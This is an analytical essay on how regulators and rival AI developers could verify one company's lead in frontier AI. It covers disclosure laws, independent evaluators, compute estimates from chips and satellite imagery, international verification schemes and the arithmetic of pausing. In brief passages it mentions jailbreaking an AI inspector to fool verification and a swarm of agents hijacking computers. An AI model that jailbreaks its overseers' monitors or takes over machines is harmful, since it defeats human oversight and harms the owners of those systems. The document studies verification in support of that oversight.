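California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on the subject. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of those risks, by default every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is broadly similar. Neither law requires developers to provide a compute ledger or report the share of research that AI does, so a developer could comply fully without disclosing how fast it was improving.

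The European Union's AI Act is more specific about compute. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document the compute used for training and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. But these duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and generally not to a model it uses purely for its own research, so European regulators may know least about the leader's most important model.

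The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its own commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls. An auditor could examine a company's safety controls thoroughly without checking whether its research had doubled in speed.

Even where a law requires a plan, nobody may be checking that the company follows it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares this to a law that made public companies disclose their income but provided no auditors. Under such a law, Walmart could report any number it liked, and investors would have little reason to believe it. Leicht's *Send Them In* argues that the US government should empower third-party evaluators and secure their access to the companies, so that they have a right to access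 and don't depend on a company's goodwill.

### Secrets, independence and too few people

Companies object that a verifier often needs the same evidence a rival would most like to have. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions, and Anthropic describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive. Full disclosure could also shrink the lead that the verifier is trying to measure.

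Verifying a lead takes much less disclosure than explaining one, however. A verifier could read the whole ledger and publish only that the company uses between 30% and 40% of its compute for research, or that it finished its best internal model three to four months before its best public one. Financial auditors work this way. They see a company's full accounts, and the public sees totals and an opinion. Readers have to trust the verifier, but a second evaluator with the same access could reduce the need for trust by going through the same records and stating whether it reached the same conclusion.

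Auditors also have established rules about what to count, which AI evaluators mostly lack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework for being far more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would assess companies, even though everything else depends on these. Until there is an agreed definition of research compute, two honest verifiers could use the same ledger and report different shares of compute going to research.

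Independence is a harder problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding risks losing its access, even if nobody threatens to remove it. Even METR, which accepts no payment, relies on the companies for access. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He compares the assessment to contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it should not count as outside verification.

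Both companies have adopted some protection against such conflicts. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, and OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. These rules address financial interests, but the companies still invite their own evaluators. A law could change that by having a public agency license and assign the evaluators.

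There are also very few people to assign. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice, and expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, so two of the leading developers draw on the same small organisation.

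Krell is probably right about a full audit, in which the six would have to look for every kind of danger, but checking a lead is a smaller job. A team of six would need less than two weeks to check the sample of 400 agent tasks, and the monthly ledger would need attention mainly when it didn't add up. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that broad rights to information, continuous monitoring and long familiarity with one company matter more than stationing an inspector in the building. A verifier who has seen a developer's ledger every month for a year will notice an odd entry sooner than a larger team on its first visit.

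Having METR at both companies could even help. If both agreed, METR could give their internal models the same tests and apply the same definitions to their records, which two separate evaluators are unlikely to do. That would cover two American developers, but verifiers would still have to assess any rival without such an agreement, in China or elsewhere, from outside.

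## How can the rivals' side of the comparison be checked?

A lead is a difference between two developers, so a verifier with full access only to the leader has just one of the two numbers needed to calculate it. Suppose Alder's best internal model scores 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Birch's best released model scores 164. Alder's lead is six points only if Birch has no better unreleased model. If Birch has one that scores 169, the lead is one point, and the verifier could not learn this from Alder's records.

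### Rivals that agree to a common verifier

A shared verifier would see several developers' records and publish only the result of comparing them. The closest published idea is the "AI inspector" that IFP describes. This is a trusted AI system that reads sensitive information in another party's systems, reports only what is necessary, such as that nobody has breached an agreement, and then wipes its memory. IFP describes it as a way to check compliance with agreements, not to compare capabilities, so the following design is only an illustration.

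Alder, Birch and a third company, Cedar, appoint one verifier. Each quarter, it tests each company's best internal model on the same day, with the same secret questions, tools and budget per answer. It also reads the companies' registers of training runs and compute ledgers. The verifier then answers a question the companies fixed in advance, such as whether any of them is at least four months ahead of the other two.

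Most of the preparation would go into agreeing on definitions. Suppose Alder dates its models from the end of training, and Birch dates its own from their first use by staff, six weeks later. Two equally good models that finished training on the same day would then appear six weeks apart. The companies would also have to agree on whether a model still in training counts, and on a common unit for the computing power of different chips. Epoch AI uses H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. But chips' real performance can differ from their specifications, so two companies with equal compute by this measure may not be able to do the same amount of work with it.

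Even a short answer reveals some information about the companies' scores. If only Alder and Birch take part and the verifier publishes a gap of six points, Alder can work out Birch's exact score from its own. With three companies, the verifier could publish the gap between first and second place without naming them. If Alder scored 170, it would then not know whether its nearest competitor scored 164 or 176.

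A yes-or-no answer reveals less, but four well-chosen questions can narrow a lead of between zero and 16 months to a one-month range, so the companies would also have to limit the number of questions. Some leakage is unavoidable, because Alder would learn from a "yes" that it can slow down, and Birch may conclude that it needs to hurry.

Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how two parties can find out which of their secret numbers is larger without showing the numbers to anyone. With such a protocol, the companies would not need to trust one verifier with all their secrets, but someone would still have to confirm that each company had entered its true score. If an AI did the inspecting instead, IFP warns that the inspected company could prepare jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. IFP expects companies and inspectors to keep adapting to each other's methods,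 so it recommends using several methods of verification and checking that their results agree.

Competition law is another obstacle. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and companies that learned of each other's progress and then all slowed down could look like a cartel. Publishing only a summary through a neutral party would reduce the risk, but a summary covering two or three companies would hide little about each one. IFP wants the antitrust authorities to offer safe harbours, meaning protection from lawsuits, to companies that share intelligence about distillation attacks. It also wants Congress to strengthen a bill on the subject, which as drafted would give companies only a defence to raise in court, probably after they had handed over many documents. Neither proposal covers comparing the companies' own capabilities or pausing in response to the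 result, which would probably need a broader exemption or a government order.

The result would also cover only the companies that join. A company might stay out because it is behind and doesn't want to alarm its investors, or because it is secretly ahead and wants to avoid pressure to slow down.

### Rivals that do not cooperate

Anyone can test a rival's released models, but these tests miss unreleased models, so the scores give only a minimum for the rival's capabilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), notes that a dishonest developer might also recognise the tester, for instance from its internet address, and give false results, although recognising tests may be difficult.

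Outsiders usually start with chips when they estimate research capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses financial reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate how many AI chips each designer has sold. Most of its 90% intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. The figures are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips.

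Not all chips sold are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two.

Working out who uses the chips is even harder. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* points out, and Google DeepMind uses only part of Google's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's own TPU chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a fairly narrow range of 3.1 to 4.5 million, but this covers the whole company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes separate estimates for five developers, all American, but these combine the chips used for research, training and serving customers.

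Errors in these estimates carry over into any comparison. Suppose the leader appears to have 3.5 times its rival's compute, as in Parrack's estimate, and each company's figure could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way. If the errors are independent, the true ratio could be from about 2 to 6.2. With the exponent of 0.51 that Parrack's numbers imply, the leader's research would be 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast as its rival's. A verifier who has seen the leader's ledger can remove the error in the leader's figure, but that only narrows the range to 1.5 to 2.3.

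Outsiders can also estimate compute from electricity use. AI data centres produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, then calculates the power available to the computers:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

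Dividing the estimated power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, gives the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

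Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database included 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are often public. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss but could together hold a significant amount of compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one independent check on public lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy and completeness.

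Even a perfect estimate of a site's power may not show who is using the site. According to IFP, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. Images of Chinese data centres would have missed those chips, and images of the Thai data centre would not have shown that Moonshot was renting them.

Intelligence agencies have more ways to learn about rivals' progress. IFP wants American agencies to collect information from Chinese regulators, AI executives, lead researchers and company computer systems. They would combine intercepted communications and human sources with satellite and infrared images and records of the chip supply chain. Agencies don't publish how accurate the resulting estimates are. Baker and colleagues say that the effectiveness of intelligence work is unclear and that third parties find it hard to verify. A developer that paused because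 of a classified estimate would have to trust the government without being able to check the estimate.

### Why automated research is harder to detect than a training run

IFP explains that simple power meters at a data centre could help to distinguish training from running a finished model, because training typically draws more power and, since the chips work in step, draws it in large coordinated peaks. Early evidence suggests that the two are easy to tell apart if nobody disguises the work. The method may fail if a developer makes its training look like running a model for customers, or tampers with the meters.

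An AI agent doing research is an already trained model, so the chips running it do the same kind of calculation as when helping a customer with code. A developer can spread its agents over many data centres, whereas the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. The agents' experiments do involve training, but many are small.

Research agents may also use too little of the total compute for outsiders to notice. In Alder's ledger from the previous section, they used 6 million of 72 million chip-hours, about 8%. An estimate that could be off by a factor of 1.5 is too imprecise to reveal a share of that size, or a doubling of it. Subtracting customer use still leaves a wide range. If a rival's total compute is estimated at 100 units, with the same margin of error, and its sales suggest that customers use 60, anywhere from 7 to 90 units could be left for research and training.

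Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They expect that smaller deployments of a frontier model could go undetected within the margins of error of power meters and similar sensors. Such deployments also need so few people that interviews and whistleblower programmes would be unreliable. Only security features inside the chips, or taps on the network between them, might reveal small-scale use. Automation makes interviews and whistleblower programmes even less reliable, because if agents replace most of a 200-person research team, perhaps ten people are left who could report a violation.

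All this weakens rules that count only training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes such rules. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations (DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$) and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. But a developer could keep every run below the limit while its agents looked for ways to train better models with the same number of operations.

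If software efficiency triples each year, as the draft assumes, then in a little over four years a run too small to need approval could match what $10^{24}$ operations achieve today. At the higher estimate of tenfold a year, this would take two years. For this reason, the draft also bans research into better methods.

Scher and colleagues designed their draft agreement to take effect before AI could automate AI research. They acknowledge that once it can, the rules must cover running models as well as training them, which would require more invasive measures. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026, so part of what the agreement was meant to prevent has already happened. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also expects that checking only a model's total training compute, or how a country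 divides its chips between training and running models, will not be enough.

### Proposals for verification between states

Most work on verification concerns limits that states might agree on. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably need to agree on such limits. Checking that a rival has kept to a limit differs from measuring how far behind it is, but the evidence overlaps, because a full account of another country's chips and their uses would also reveal much of its research capacity.

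According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to check both that a country's declared uses of compute are genuine and follow the rules, and that it has no undeclared uses, whether in known or hidden data centres. Someone who wants to cheat will target the weakest check. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people and three on hardware. The table also includes on-site inspections, which Scher and colleagues rely on, and lists power meters separately from the spot checks that IFP recommends.

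| Method | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | People disclose violations or contradict each other | Usable now, but effectiveness unclear |
| Inspectors in data centres | They have continuous physical access to the chips | Usable now, but intrusive |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measured use must match declared use | Meters exist, but disguise may defeat them |
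| Spot checks | A trusted computer repeats a sample of the declared work | Needs research and computers both sides trust |
| Network taps | Devices record or fingerprint the data that chips exchange | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| Security features in chips | Chips keep reliable logs of what they run | Basic versions exist, but robust ones need new designs |

Only the first two methods could support an agreement now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. IFP thinks a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or the shutdown of data centres. It warns that without better tools, an agreement to pace AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

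*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a less intrusive method. Devices on every cable into or out of a data centre would hash all the data passing through, producing the same kind of fingerprint that can identify a model's file. An auditor could later pick some of the hashes and demand the data behind them, which would go to a secure facility that checks compliance without exposing the contents. A special gateway would also remove hidden signals that the hashes can't capture. This is meant to make it infeasible to get the results of undeclared work out through the cables, which would make secret research much less useful. A developer could still apply the results inside the same data centre, so other checks would have to cover what happens there.

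The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would rely first on existing methods. Any group of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence services and police would search for existing chips using supply records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have continuous access to the chips while member states developed monitoring tools that work inside them.

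To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. This check looks promising for automated research because inspectors wouldn't need to find the agents that did it, but it would work only if the developer used the new method where inspectors could see it. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but saw no political will to do so.

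Plan A, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would let AI development continue under joint American and Chinese regulation. *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would track 98.5% of chips through audited data centres called "whitesites" (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). The world may have had 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the untracked 1.5% of that total would be 240,000. GPT-6 Astra's training run used more than 100,000 chips, probably of a newer and more powerful type, so the untracked chips might be enough for a run of similar size if one group could gather them.

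Under the plan, companies would also publish their research so that none could hide a dangerous breakthrough, and, as a deterrent, each side's newest computers would be placed where the other could reach them if the deal collapsed. A duty to publish would make automated research easier to check, but it would not expose a secret project. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain about them. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* says the plan would make cheating visible and damaging to the cheater, but objects that people would still have to interpret the evidence, for example by deciding whether a discrepancy in a country's chip count comes from a clerical mistake or a secret programme.

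IFP focuses on building verification tools and does not propose a treaty. It says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. It recommends that government and industry form a consortium to fund prototypes, provide hardware for testing, and build a data centre whose work outsiders can verify. In one proposed competition, teams would run real AI workloads on small clusters under mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP also wants the Commerce Department to keep a register of AI chips, and it wants American officials to use the dialogue with China announced in September to discuss which verification methods each side would accept.

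Some rules might be impossible to check even with good hardware. IFP gives the example of a rule that developers may use reinforcement learning only to make models safer. A verifier would have to judge the purpose of the training, which may be impossible in principle. A rule that let research agents work on safety but not capabilities would raise the same difficulty.

Plan A assumes that the verification technology will take one to two years to develop. If work had begun in earnest when the plan came out, the tools would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have what Altman calls a "true automated researcher" by March 2028.

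## How good must the estimate be before a developer pauses on it?

A developer that considers a pause before the verification tools are ready will have to act on a rough estimate of its lead. Anthropic already has a rule that depends on such an estimate.

### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic once wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic (2026) removed that commitment in version 3.0, published on February 24. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

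GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives two of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. First, if the company slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research. Second, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new condition similarly gives a company a reason to understate its lead.

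Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had let people believe it was binding itself to pause unilaterally. But he points out that the company could always revise its policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. On that account, the old promise also depended on rivals, but on their policies rather than on how far behind they were.

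As for who judges the lead, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that big advances in capability need the approval of senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. He reads the policy as a plan that the company can change at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic. Anthropic had already clarified two passages by April, in version 3.1.

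Whether a lead is "significant" depends on which competitor it is measured against and how long the pause would last. In August, Anthropic's best released model was about three weeks ahead of OpenAI's but more than four months ahead of Moonshot's. A rule based on the nearest competitor would hardly ever require a pause, but one based on the nearest Chinese competitor might. A lead that is long enough for a two-week security fix can also be too short for a year of research. A workable definition would therefore state how long a pause the lead must cover and how much risk of losing the lead the company accepts.

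### A two-month pause in numbers

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Alder wants to stop all capabilities work for two months. Its best guess is that it is three months ahead of Birch, with a 90% range of one to nine months. Assume that the uncertainty is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the lead follows a bell curve. Assume too that Birch needs as long to cover the ground as Alder did, so a three-month lead lasts three months. (The formulas for other cases are in the section on pauses.) The probability that a pause of $t$ months loses the lead is then

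$$P(\text{lead} < t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \ln 3}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and $\sigma$ measures how uncertain the estimate is. A range of one to nine months makes $\sigma$ about 0.67, and the two-month pause loses the lead with a probability of about 27%. If verification narrows the range to between 2 and 4.5 months, $\sigma$ falls to about 0.25 and the probability to 5%.

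| Length of the pause | Chance of losing the lead, range 1 to 9 months | Chance of losing the lead, range 2 to 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Six weeks | 12% | Under 1% |
| Two months | 27% | 5% |
| Three months | 50% | 50% |
| Six months | 85% | Over 99% |

Verification helps most with pauses somewhat shorter than the best guess of Alder's lead. If Alder accepts a 10% risk of losing its lead, it can pause for 1.3 months on the rough estimate and 2.2 months on the verified one, a difference of about four weeks. Alder doesn't need a better estimate to pause for two weeks. A better estimate wouldn't help it justify a six-month pause either, because the narrower range rules out the cases in which Alder is much further ahead than it thinks.

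Whether a 27% chance of losing the lead is too high depends on how the harm from losing it compares with the benefit of the pause. Let $B$ be that benefit, after subtracting costs such as lost sales, and $C$ the harm. Alder should pause if $B$ is greater than the probability of losing the lead times $C$. On the rough estimate, the pause is worthwhile if $C/B$ is less than about four. On the verified estimate, it is worthwhile if $C/B$ is less than 20. Verification therefore changes Alder's decision only if the ratio is between about four and 20. If the ratio is lower, Alder should pause now, and if it is higher, Alder shouldn't pause for two months on either estimate.

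Nobody has measured $C$, and Anthropic has given conflicting signals about it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms of the company, which includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". But Amodei writes that his "Race to the Top", in which one company's good safety practices push others to adopt them, still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, second place is only a setback, and a fairly poor estimate might be good enough.

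The verifier might also find that the lead is smaller than Alder thought. Suppose the verified estimate has a median of 1.5 months and the same proportional uncertainty. Alder would then have an 88% chance of losing its lead if it paused for two months, so checking first would have helped it avoid a serious mistake.

The example treats the length of the pause as fixed, but Alder could stop for one month, check Birch's progress and then decide whether to stop for a second. This makes a rough estimate less dangerous, provided that Alder would notice Birch's progress in time.

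### Promises that depend on evidence

A promise to pause if the lead is large enough also needs a standard of proof. Suppose Alder has promised to stop for two months whenever its lead is at least that long. On the rough estimate, it is 73% confident that the condition holds. If the promise takes effect when the condition is more likely than not, Alder has to pause. If it requires 90% confidence, Alder doesn't have to, although a verifier could raise its confidence to 95% even if the lead stayed the same. The stricter standard therefore lets a company avoid ever having to pause by never measuring its lead well, while the looser one may make it pause for two months when its lead is shorter than that.

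The decision is harder for a company that will pause only if its safeguards are inadequate and its lead is significant. If it is 70% confident of each condition, and the two judgements are independent, it should be only 49% confident that both hold. Evidence of danger will probably be ambiguous as well, so a company that waits until both conditions are clear may pause too late for it to be useful.

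One remedy is to require a company at the top of the public rankings to act as if its lead were significant unless it can show otherwise. Mowshowitz cites a related test from the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, which uses Version 3.0's distinction between what Anthropic will do on its own and what it thinks every developer should have to do. Wildeford thinks that if Anthropic doesn't meet the second standard at least while it leads, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed. This test is easier to apply than a threshold in months, unless two companies are nearly tied.

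A developer can also make a pause conditional on what its rivals do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, calls Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept". A condition based on the developer's lead is stronger in one respect, because a single company can meet it without anyone else's agreement.

### Stopping whatever the lead

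Some people think the lead is irrelevant. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". In his post "Against SURA", quoted in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he defines its supporters as people who think companies worried about AI risk must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. They also think these companies' employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and that countries that share the worry should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others don't.

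Alexander opposes this, although he wants a global pause. In Mowshowitz's summary of the argument, Plan A covers every attempt to get a global pause, including the AI Futures Project's plan of that name, and Plan C covers everything else. Alexander thinks Plan A is best but will probably fail, and that in many of the futures that go well, Plan C worked. Plan C depends on developers that take the risks seriously. If those developers stop and their most worried employees leave, the race continues under people who worry less. He would therefore work for a global pause while preparing for that effort to fail.

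Mowshowitz supports at least the main message of the people Alexander criticises. He thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop, and that people who quit the major developers while raising the alarm do achieve something. He also says that the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to.

Much of the dispute is about $C$, the harm from losing the lead. In this summary of Alexander's case, one of the assumptions that would justify SURA is that making AI safe is nearly hopeless under Plan C's conditions. If so, a careful developer's lead adds little safety, so $C$ is small and the company should stop however far ahead it is. If Plan C has a fair chance of working, $C$ is large and Alexander's objection to a permanent stop is strong, but it is much weaker against a limited pause. A company with a three-month lead that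 stops for two months can return in first place with its staff and influence, so anyone who shares Alexander's view has good reason to want the lead measured.

A pause by everyone is a different proposal because the leader keeps its lead, so nobody has to know the lead's size before agreeing. Each developer does need to know whether the others have really stopped. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue by Alexander, an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead, and the supporter keeps explaining that China would pause too. The supporter concedes that China might refuse, or agree and then secretly break the agreement.

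### Is there a lead to spend?

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), published under a pseudonym on November 29, infers from Anthropic's behaviour a plan that the company has not announced. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause and use its lead to do safety research. Afterwards it would complete the rapid self-improvement of AI and gamble on a "pivotal act", one decisive step that permanently changes the world's situation. CA23 gives Anthropic some credit, since few people have worked out any complete route to lasting safety and Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. One of CA23's objections is that, as things stand, Anthropic's lead will be less than a month, which limits how long it could pause.

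The public scores fit this if OpenAI is the rival that matters, but not if only Chinese developers count, because the gap to them was still about seven months in November. Amodei's own figures are in between. He writes in his second essay that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

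Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, and that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By August, its lead over OpenAI was down to about three weeks. OpenAI released several strong models in the meantime, so the delay doesn't explain all of the change, but an estimate from February would have been badly out of date by the summer. Anthropic's researchers were using a version of Mythos by March, so the company lost sales and public standing but continued its own work, and it would have given up more by pausing that work too.

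If CA23 is right, better measurement would hardly affect the decision. A company with a lead of about three weeks can't use it to do much safety research, whether the true figure is two weeks or four. To get more time, it would need an agreement with its nearest rivals. The relevant lead would then be the group's lead over everyone outside the agreement, which for the American developers together means their lead over China.

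### How much time does safety work need?

Amodei argues that the extra year or two he hopes to gain would have helped little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world. He compares studying the safety of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are advanced enough to learn from. He also fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

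Lifland expects it will take researchers many years to know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He doubts that a year or two would be enough even if AI speeds up the research, and he calls the companies' plans for that "nebulous". If AI made safety research ten times faster, a seven-month lead would provide almost six years' worth of work. But an AI that could do this would be close to the level at which mistakes become catastrophic, which is presumably why a company might want to save its lead for that moment.

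A developer that slows down alone can delay the first model with a critical level of capability by at most the length of its lead. Suppose Alder would reach that level in 12 months at full speed and Birch in 15. Alder can stop for three months or slow down evenly over the whole period, but the delay is at most three months because Birch reaches that level in month 15. The delay can be longer only if Birch slows down too.

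For the United States and China, the limit is between the observed seven months and the year or so that AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American development halted. A year is the bottom of Amodei's range. Gaining a year without China's agreement would require every American developer to join in and would use up the country's entire lead, which Amodei wants to keep. Lifland suspects Amodei believes that slowing down only in the United States would be enough, but admits that Amodei doesn't say so, and Amodei's plan does include trying to coordinate with China. If Lifland is right about how long the work takes, measuring the lead better would not change the conclusion.

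The steps Anthropic has taken so far require much less lead. Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimates that waiting 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research, throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. It estimates that the six-week postponement of pretraining would cause a delay of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The postponement has less effect because it happens only once and other research continues, while the 14-day wait applies to every new model. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If the modelling is roughly right, Anthropic needed hardly any information about its lead to take either step, and it gained only a small part of the year it says would help.

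A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to require, would slow developers more. Lifland estimates, with high uncertainty and on generous assumptions, that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. Such delays would use up a large part of a seven-month lead if Chinese developers did not slow down as well.

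Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". The initial pause could start on today's evidence, because the US lead is probably long enough to cover a few months. Resuming that slowly would require far better estimates, because a country that deliberately keeps its lead close to zero can lose it through an error of a few weeks, and public estimates have larger errors than that.

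### When rivals hear about the lead

The example of Alder and Birch assumed that Birch's speed stays the same. But if Alder announces that it is three months ahead and will pause for two, Birch may see a chance to overtake it and respond by moving chips from serving customers to research. If this makes Birch 25% faster, Alder would lose any lead shorter than 2.5 months during the pause. With the verified estimate, Alder's chance of losing its lead would rise from 5% to 23%. That would cancel most of the benefit of verification, since the chance was 27% with a rough estimate and no reaction from Birch.

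There is little direct evidence on how developers react to such news. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", though he thinks a leader has more power to raise others' standards. Mowshowitz is harsher, saying that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. But rivals have also matched restraint. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, although that is a much smaller concession than stopping research.

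A rival could also slow down on hearing the news. Birch may be racing because it believes Alder is a year ahead and about to win. If it learned that the gap was three months and that Alder had really stopped, it might accept a joint pause that it would have refused before. But Birch would have to be able to believe both claims. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original November date for Anthropic's pretraining run or will see the day it starts. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would want more evidence.

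All this is a much stronger reason to be careful about publishing a lead than to avoid measuring it. Alder could learn the figure privately from a verifier and announce only that it is pausing, with the verifier's confirmation that the work has stopped. Birch would still learn something, because a company that voluntarily stops for two months presumably thinks its lead is large enough to allow it. But Birch would not learn whether the lead was three months or nine, so it could not tell whether extra effort would be enough to overtake Alder.
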